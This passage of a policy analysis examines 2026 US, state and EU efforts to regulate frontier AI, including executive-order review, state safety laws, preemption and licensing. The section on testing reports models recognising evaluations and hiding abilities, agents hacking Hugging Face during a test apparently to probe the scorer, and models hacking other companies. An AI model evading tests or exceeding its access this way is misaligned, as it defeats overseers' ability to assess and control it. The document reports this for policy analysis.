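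Several news organisations credit David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advises Trump. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also relays Politico's more mundane explanation that the top chief executives couldn't attend. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he may have needed little persuading.

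It is less clear whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg influenced the decision. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) found that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that he still didn't know what the order contained and that Trump had called him only after declining to sign. Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke with Trump after the decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report. Nobody has released a log of the calls, which could settle the question.

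Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026). So the cancellation was a victory for some people in the industry over others, including these two developers, which were the most likely to have models in the programme.

### What changed in the signed text

Gizmodo published the whole May draft, so anyone can compare it with the order in the Federal Register. The section on frontier models is almost identical in both, and the only important change is from 90 days to 30.

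The May draft already included the voluntary form, the limit to advanced models and the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, so some accounts of the negotiations seem to give the negotiators too much credit. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with the voluntary form, the limit and the shorter window. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for the clause. Sacks may have won the three terms in the May draft earlier, or stopped other officials from removing them, but he didn't add them after the cancellation.

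Companies had asked for 14 days, according to AFP, so the cut from 90 days to 30 gave them 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. Industry representatives argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. An industry source also asked whether a developer could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. AFP attributes the request only to "tech companies", so it is unclear which of them deserve credit for the compromise.

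There was also a practical argument for a shorter period. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each spent the full 90 days with the government, officials would have about six models to examine at once, compared with about two if the period were 30 days.

The cut still matters less than it would in a compulsory system. It mainly reduced how much time officials could request under the order.

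The industry didn't win every argument. Before the cancellation, an industry source questioned why the Treasury should take a leading role in finding software flaws when CISA and NIST normally did that work. The signed order kept the Treasury's role.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the result. Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Their approval is weak evidence that they influenced the result, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also supported the 90-day version.

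Law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that killing even a voluntary system would backfire on its opponents. Officials would still want access to dangerous models, and without settled rules they would improvise under pressure. The export-control letter to Anthropic fits that prediction, since it arrived before the agencies had built the framework.

### The campaign for mandatory testing

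Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to require testing of advanced models. Mitchell cites a survey by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 82 per cent of American voters supported compulsory early access for the government. Senior administration officials were also divided, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed.

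Bannon's coalition didn't get mandatory testing. It may have made it harder for Trump to abandon the order completely, but he had several other reasons to act, including the alarm that Mythos caused among officials and banks.

Critics disagreed over whether the signed order gave the government too little power or too much. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government punish companies it disliked, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order a win for the military-industrial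 complex.

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the finished framework. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

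### California and New York

The clearest case of a company changing a bill is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but it would not have required them to get anyone's approval before release.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators a list of changes it wanted. It argued that safety practices were still developing, so the state should punish developers whose carelessness caused a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. In August legislators dropped a planned regulator, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and limited the state's power to seek fines before harm occurred. Wiener said he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's proposals.

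Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked Newsom in a public letter to sign the bill.

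Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said his main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. That argument could justify a wider law as easily as a narrower one. The companies wanted the veto, but he may have had other reasons for it, or their lobbying may have influenced him more than he admitted.

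A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether a model is safe enough to release. New York followed a similar course with its RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
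| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill within days, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change. By June 2026, Anthropic was itself proposing compulsory independent evaluation.

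Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She said the changes were meant to match California's law and create a common standard. Technology companies had lobbied her, and a common standard suited them because one safety plan could satisfy most of both laws. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's.

### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

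Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a similar law in Utah. HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent.

On 12 February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter proposed no amendments. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The episode is good evidence of the White House's influence but not of any company's, although the result suited companies that wanted fewer state laws.

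Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act, which mainly covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. xAI, Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had sued to stop the law. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 because businesses objected and Polis had doubts.

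The trade association CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice shows developers how to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. They consulted hundreds of organisations and held separate workshops for model developers.

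The first draft of the code required every developer of a powerful model to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final code lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Civil-society groups criticised the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list, while developers had argued that the code should stay within the Act and concentrate on risks specific to powerful models.

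Outside testing largely survived in the final code. In February 2025, Google complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, partly because they included third-party testing. The final code still calls for independent evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. These exceptions could matter a good deal, since few outside organisations can test frontier models well.

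Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission kept the August 2025 start date for the rules on general-purpose models.

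### Why the companies disagree

In July 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one federal review for all developers. The same month, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others defended open-weight models in a joint letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that run on their own computers, so they can withdraw a model when ordered to, as Anthropic did in June. If all developers went through the same review, rivals couldn't gain sales by skipping it. A shared review might also be more predictable than another letter from the Commerce Department.

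Companies that publish their weights could hardly obey such an order. Nvidia and Microsoft also have commercial reasons to want many companies using open models, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft sells the computing services. But open models benefit others too, since outside researchers can study them closely and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an AI company.

The groups disagree internally on some questions and agree with each other on others. Microsoft signed the EU's code, but Meta didn't. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. A company could also support one part of a regime without the rest. Anthropic's October draft bill would have kept audits but made it harder for officials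 to stop a model.

### The fight over state laws

Technology companies have complained about differing state rules since California voters adopted a privacy law in 2020 (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). They want Congress to set one national standard for AI. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

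CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. These counts include AI legislation of every kind, from political deepfakes to chatbots, so they overstate how much applies to frontier developers. Butler, who leads EPIC, replies that there is no evidence that companies can't comply with existing laws.

The first big attempt to override state AI laws came in the 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz proposed taking federal money from states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew her support and proposed an amendment to remove the provision (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

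The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was, because even Cruz voted for removal once the provision had no chance. The industry and its allies still lost, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and put some states' broadband money at risk. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. These moves can still discourage legislators, because a state has to pay lawyers even if it wins.

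In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits and the limits on states would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

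Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned in a letter that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

In July the sponsors split the package into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which would restrict the states in only three areas, including incident reporting. The change met part of the critics' complaint, but the sponsors also split the package because it would otherwise have gone through as many as eight committees.

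The duties on developers changed as well. The deadline for reporting most incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. But a developer with $1 billion in revenue would need only one audit a year under the July bill, down from two under the June draft, because the bill reserves six-monthly assessments for developers with revenue above $5 billion. The sponsors invited public comments on the draft but haven't said whether a company's comments led to this change.

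### Election money and its results

AI companies and their allies funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

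On 3 November the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of them may have cared mostly about electricity bills or a nearby data centre, and the result doesn't show how they felt about testing frontier models.

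We also can't tell from this what the money achieved. Leading the Future and Public First both supported candidates from each party, so we can't judge either group by how the Democrats did. Their success rates would be misleading too, because a group can back candidates who would have won anyway. Researchers would learn more by comparing close primaries in which only one side spent heavily with similar ones in which neither did.

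Fiefia's race suggests that a Republican can support AI regulation and still win. Four months after the White House opposed his bill, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Voters may have chosen him for reasons other than his record on AI.

### The FRONTIER Act after the election

On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act. It would make federal law a floor, replacing weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, it would replace a state's 15-day deadline but not a 24-hour one. The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties in this area.

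A developer that sells everywhere would still have to follow the strictest state's law, so a federal floor would leave much of the patchwork in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change as part of a run of setbacks for the industry. A floor would also cause disputes about which law is more protective, for example if a state required reports within 24 hours but from fewer companies than the federal law does.

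Trahan was also planning to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

The election probably explains the timing. In July, Republicans controlled the House and she needed their support to advance a bill, but from January her own party would control it. State lawmakers and advocacy groups had been asking for stronger protection of state laws since June, so they influenced at most the direction she took, and the new majority gave her the chance to take it.

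Companies still have ways to block or change the bill. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats won. Trump could also veto the bill, and the Democrats are about 31 seats short of the two-thirds majority needed to overturn a veto in a full House. Any law before 2029 will probably need Republican support or Trump's consent, and the industry can ask for a stronger override of state laws in return.

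## How do the older cases compare with frontier AI?

In nine of the ten older disputes below, officials eased a security rule, at least temporarily, after companies objected. These cases don't show that a coalition would probably narrow a gate for frontier AI, because they are few and AI models differ from cameras and encryption software in ways that affect both the gate and the campaign against it.

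### Ten older disputes and a recent one

The ratings for public attention are rough judgements. "High" means that the dispute reached ordinary voters or many legislators, and "low" means that mostly specialists followed it.

| Case | Security agency's role | Coalition | Public attention | Narrower text on offer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, US, 1996–2000 | NSA helped review licences | Broad and united: companies, privacy groups, both parties | High | Yes, a single technical review | Most licences ended; NSA still saw product details |
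| Encryption, China, 2000 | Encryption commission worked with the spy service | United: foreign firms and trade groups | Medium | Yes, specialised products only | Narrowed for about two decades |
| Security products, China, 2009 | Police ministry ran a separate licence | United: foreign governments and trade groups | Low | Yes, government purchases only | Narrowed, but returned from 2017 |
| Intrusion software, US, 2015–21 | None visible | Broad: security firms, researchers, critics of spyware | Medium | Yes, exemptions for fixing flaws | Draft dropped, then a narrower rule |
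| Satellite images, US, 2020 | Defense Department advised | Mostly united: satellite firms | Low | Yes, fewer limits where others sell the data | Almost all permanent limits ended |
| Laptops, India, 2023 | None visible | Computer makers and the US government | Medium | No, makers asked for delay | Lighter authorisation |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU, 2024 | Cyber agencies receive reports of flaws | Manufacturers and open-source groups, with different aims | Low | Yes, shorter product lists | Mostly narrowed, wider in places |
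| Cloud certificate, EU, 2024 | French cyber agency ran a stricter scheme | Split: American sellers against some European firms | Low | Yes, disclosure instead of an ownership test | Narrower draft, never adopted |
| Cameras, India, 2025 | Intelligence agencies gave warnings | Foreign and Indian makers, though some local rivals stood to gain | Medium | No, makers asked for delay | Refused |
| Smartphones, India, 2026 | None visible | Makers and privacy advocates | Medium | Yes, standards without source code review | Exemption during talks |
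| AI review order, US, 2026 | NSA director decides which models count | Split: some investors opposed a review that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted | High | Yes, 30 days instead of 90 | Shorter voluntary window |

A security agency's involvement didn't reliably stop a gate from being narrowed. The American encryption and satellite rules were narrowed more than most, even though the NSA and the Defense Department had formal roles in them. In both cases, foreign supply had made the controls less useful, and the agencies kept something in return.

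The encryption case also doesn't fit the theory that business does best when the public isn't watching. Publicity helped the companies because many people wanted privacy from the government. Publicity may hurt AI companies, since most voters in the YouGov survey supported compulsory early access for officials.

In all eight older cases where someone proposed a narrower text, the government eased its requirements to some extent. In the other two, both in India, makers asked only for delay, and the government gave way on laptops but not on cameras. This fits the idea that a workable alternative helps, but researchers can always find a narrower text after a gate has been narrowed, while an alternative that officials rejected in private may leave no record.

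These ten cases are disputes over security rules in which companies objected openly and left enough of a record for outsiders to follow. They aren't a random sample, and they probably overrepresent successes. In Baumgartner and colleagues' broader sample, policy usually stayed the same. Ten cases also can't show which of the four conditions mattered, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways.

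The table omits the aircraft, medical-device and radio gates because we know more about how they work than about who campaigned to narrow them. They are more useful for judging whether a gate for AI could work at all.

### Can anyone test a model well enough?

An aircraft maker and the FAA agree in advance which tests will show that a design meets each rule, and a wing bends the same way in a test rig as in flight. Frontier AI has no such agreed tests, and a model may behave differently in testing than in use.

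Evaluators look for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have received poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools from the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that some evaluations can provide much stronger evidence than others.

Safeguards are hard to test too, as the Amazon researchers showed when they got round Fable 5's filters.

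A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

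Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Its engineers wrote that code on purpose, and investigators could find it, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

A gate can be worthwhile even if its tests miss many dangerous models, as long as each one they catch would have done enough harm. But passing would be much weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's type certificate is, and customers might not realise this.

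One response is to avoid writing the tests into law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based British regulator for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator could replace a test once models learned to recognise it, but its wider discretion could cause legal trouble in the United States.

### Would a market gate act in time?

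A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until it leaves the factory. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Encode AI, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from this internal use. She says a barrier to release would do nothing about those risks and would lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that outside experts can't examine.

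The Hugging Face attack supports her first point, since it happened during a test and did not require a sale. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed that its models had hacked into other companies three times. A gate that applied only to sales would not have prevented attacks like these.

Her second point depends on the gate's design. If examiners could see the model while it waited, delaying its release wouldn't keep it from all outsiders. Licences required at an earlier stage, such as those Smith suggests for data centres and training runs, would cover more of the danger, but officials would have to judge a training run before anyone knew what the model could do.

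The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled devices plan some post-release updates in advance, but those devices have a fixed intended use. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer can't list every ability that retraining might improve. Requiring new approval for every change could also delay better safeguards. Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards within three weeks of the recall, and a slow review of that update would have left customers with either the weaker safeguards or no model at all.

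Approval or withdrawal has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights. The encryption controls had the same weakness after Phil Zimmermann released PGP. But one programmer could write PGP, whereas training a frontier model takes a lot of money and hardware. A gate before publication could therefore work for longer than the encryption controls did, provided no developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

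### Few developers and an ageing trigger

As Khan argues, delegation is less necessary because there are so few frontier developers. A small agency could know each developer well. It would still struggle to hire experts, though, and might depend on the companies for information, as the FAA did with Boeing.

The industry is also less united against regulation than most of those in the table. According to WLRN, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed with Dario Amodei's call in September for slower development. Trump dismissed it, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer, from Stigler's theory, is that leaders may welcome rules that hurt their rivals more. They may also believe what they say about the risks. We can't tell from their support for slowing down whether they would accept a power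 to refuse their models or only an audit.

Compute triggers suit an industry with few developers because large training runs are expensive and fairly easy to count. But the triggers become less accurate as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of hacking ability halves every year. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, which is below the 10^26 threshold in several American bills. Larger runs would also bring more models above the threshold, including some that were no longer among the most capable. If the tests worked, a trigger based on tested ability would avoid both errors.

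### Legal authority in the United States

Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules for dangerous models, conclude that Congress would have to act first. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling on deference, an agency also can't rely on a generous reading of a vague statute. No agency has clear authority over frontier models in general. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce goods to national defence, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

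Export law already gives the government some power over frontier AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the law applies most clearly to model weights because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees, not its customers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreign user's prompt "releases" a model's technology. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which people can read, but exclude object code, which machines run. They exclude object code even though a skilled programmer can, with difficulty, work back from it to source code. That weakens an argument the government could make, that a model's answers release its technology because a rival can "distil" the model by training another one on them.

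Congress could settle these questions with a statute. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Even with a statute, an agency might write its rules too slowly. Mark and Scher say White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. They say approval for a form that collects information from developers can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this. That would save months but remove a useful check. Public comments exposed the faults in the 2015 intrusion-software rule before it could hinder security researchers.

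### Free speech and prior approval

American courts are suspicious of "prior restraint", requiring the government's permission before someone can speak or publish. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects both the text that people produce with a model and the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine.

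If judges did treat a licence as a restraint on speech, they would probably require clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court. The government would also have to justify each refusal.

Much would depend on what the examiners test. A rule that developers must protect weights from theft has little to do with speech. But barring a model from explaining how to make a virus concerns the content of its answers, so the government might have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

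That standard is hard but not impossible to meet. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop Americans from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think helping someone make a biological weapon is similar enough. They are less sure that a court would accept a more abstract danger, such as losing control of a model.

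Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, uses the free-speech tradition to argue against pre-approval. He regards models as information products, closer to publications than to drugs, and notes that American law usually punishes harmful speech after it occurs. The comparison fits a model that answers questions better than one that can break into a computer network by itself.

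### Due process when the criteria are secret

The Constitution usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government revokes its licence. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden that further safeguards would put on the government. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as the Supreme Court allowed when a city seized spoiled food. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state when a developer's entitlement begins and to make licences expire, so that a developer can't claim a permanent right to a licence.

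Secret criteria make a hearing much less useful. If Congress made the NSA's classified benchmark the trigger for a compulsory gate, and a developer learned only that its model had scored above the threshold, the developer could hardly argue that the test was faulty or badly run. The present order probably avoids this legal problem because participation is voluntary and no score prevents a release.

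A 2014 case suggests how courts might handle a compulsory version. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. For AI, the government might have to give a developer the definition of a covered model, the general testing method and a summary of the results, but could withhold the test questions.

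The Cato Institute (2026) would draw a similar line. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to The Next Web.

### The case against licensing

In his argument about delay, Castro says that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI developers often release models within months of each other. A long wait would deprive customers of useful tools, including tools for fixing security flaws.

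But an AI gate need not be that slow. The FDA aims to decide on most 510(k) devices within 90 review days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. The total wait can be longer than the official period, though, because a trusted-partner stage may follow it.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. Smith, who supports licensing, warns that complex or overly broad requirements could keep a few firms dominant. A company with $20 billion in revenue can afford a large compliance department, while a newcomer may have to choose between compliance and research. Exempting small developers would help, but a successful one would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Public funding for tests would reduce that problem more than an exemption, and it would cost little because there are so few models to examine.

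The most serious objection to licensing is probably that a government can withhold approval to punish a company or to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

The treatment of Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, as Just Security notes. The government said this was partly because trust had broken down and AI models are opaque, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. After the export-control letter in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

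Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks the letter rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which weakens the claim that they were concerned only with Anthropic. However, this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

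All this happened without a licensing law, so a statute that required reasons, evidence and quick access to a judge could reduce the government's leverage. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, sees merit in a formal review limited to the largest models, with procedures that are hard to abuse. But a formal gate would give officials influence over every release, while an export-control letter is an exceptional step that attracts attention. The statute would help only if it also stopped officials from using the informal route.

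Castro adds that foreign developers would continue their work without being bound by American rules, and that determined criminals could use those developers' models. This is a good reason not to expect a gate to keep a capability out of reach forever. But a delay can still help if defenders use the time to repair their systems, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first.

### The case for licensing

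The main argument for licensing is that nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough disaster. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, explains the problem through limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Limited liability works tolerably well for a chemical plant, whose owner can buy insurance or set money aside, but it fails when the damage exceeds anything the company could pay.

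According to the article, Anthropic is seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed one million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $10 trillion. Selling the company at that valuation would cover about a fifth of the damages, and its value would surely have collapsed by then. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

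Financial commitments may strengthen the incentive to continue. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, according to the same article. The company would have to pay some $414 billion even if it paused, which would make a pause very expensive. The article calls for an authority that could order a pause regardless of such contracts.

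Opponents can answer that this shows the value of prevention, not of a licence. A gate prevents only the disasters its examiners can foresee and detect, and it could do harm if a developer relaxed its own checks after passing. Delay can also cause losses that nobody can repay, for example if a hospital suffers a cyberattack that a withheld model would have helped it prevent. These are reasons to make the gate narrow and quick, but not good reasons to rely on lawsuits for harms no company could pay for.

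The Common Dreams article also claims that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The histories of drugs and aviation show that an industry can grow under a strict gate, but they provide less evidence of how much safety the gate added, because medicine and engineering improved at the same time.

### Which changes would remove cost, and which protection?

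People on both sides could accept some forms of narrowing. The same change can be harmless or dangerous depending on how Congress or an agency writes it.

| Change | Mostly removes cost if | Removes protection if |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt some models | Tests show that they add little to what the public can already use | The exemption depends only on the developer's size |
| Shorten the deadline | The agency has enough staff to meet it | A missed deadline means approval |
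| Review fewer updates | The update repairs a flaw, and examiners can check it afterwards | The update adds new abilities |
| Accept outside tests | The agency assigns the examiner and can repeat the tests | The developer picks the examiner and the agency must accept the result |
| Exempt internal use | The model is a small experiment | The model can hack other companies' systems |
| Limit the power to refuse | Officials must give reasons and defend them in court | Officials may only recommend changes |

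The satellite rules show how the most tempting of these changes, exempting models that add little to what is already available, could go wrong. Under those rules, one foreign seller can be enough to free an American satellite from shutter control. A similar rule for AI could let one careless release exempt every other developer's model with the same abilities. If the careless developer had published its model's weights, reviewing the other models might achieve little. But if it offered the model only through its own computers, the government could still withdraw the model, and the exemption for the others should then end.
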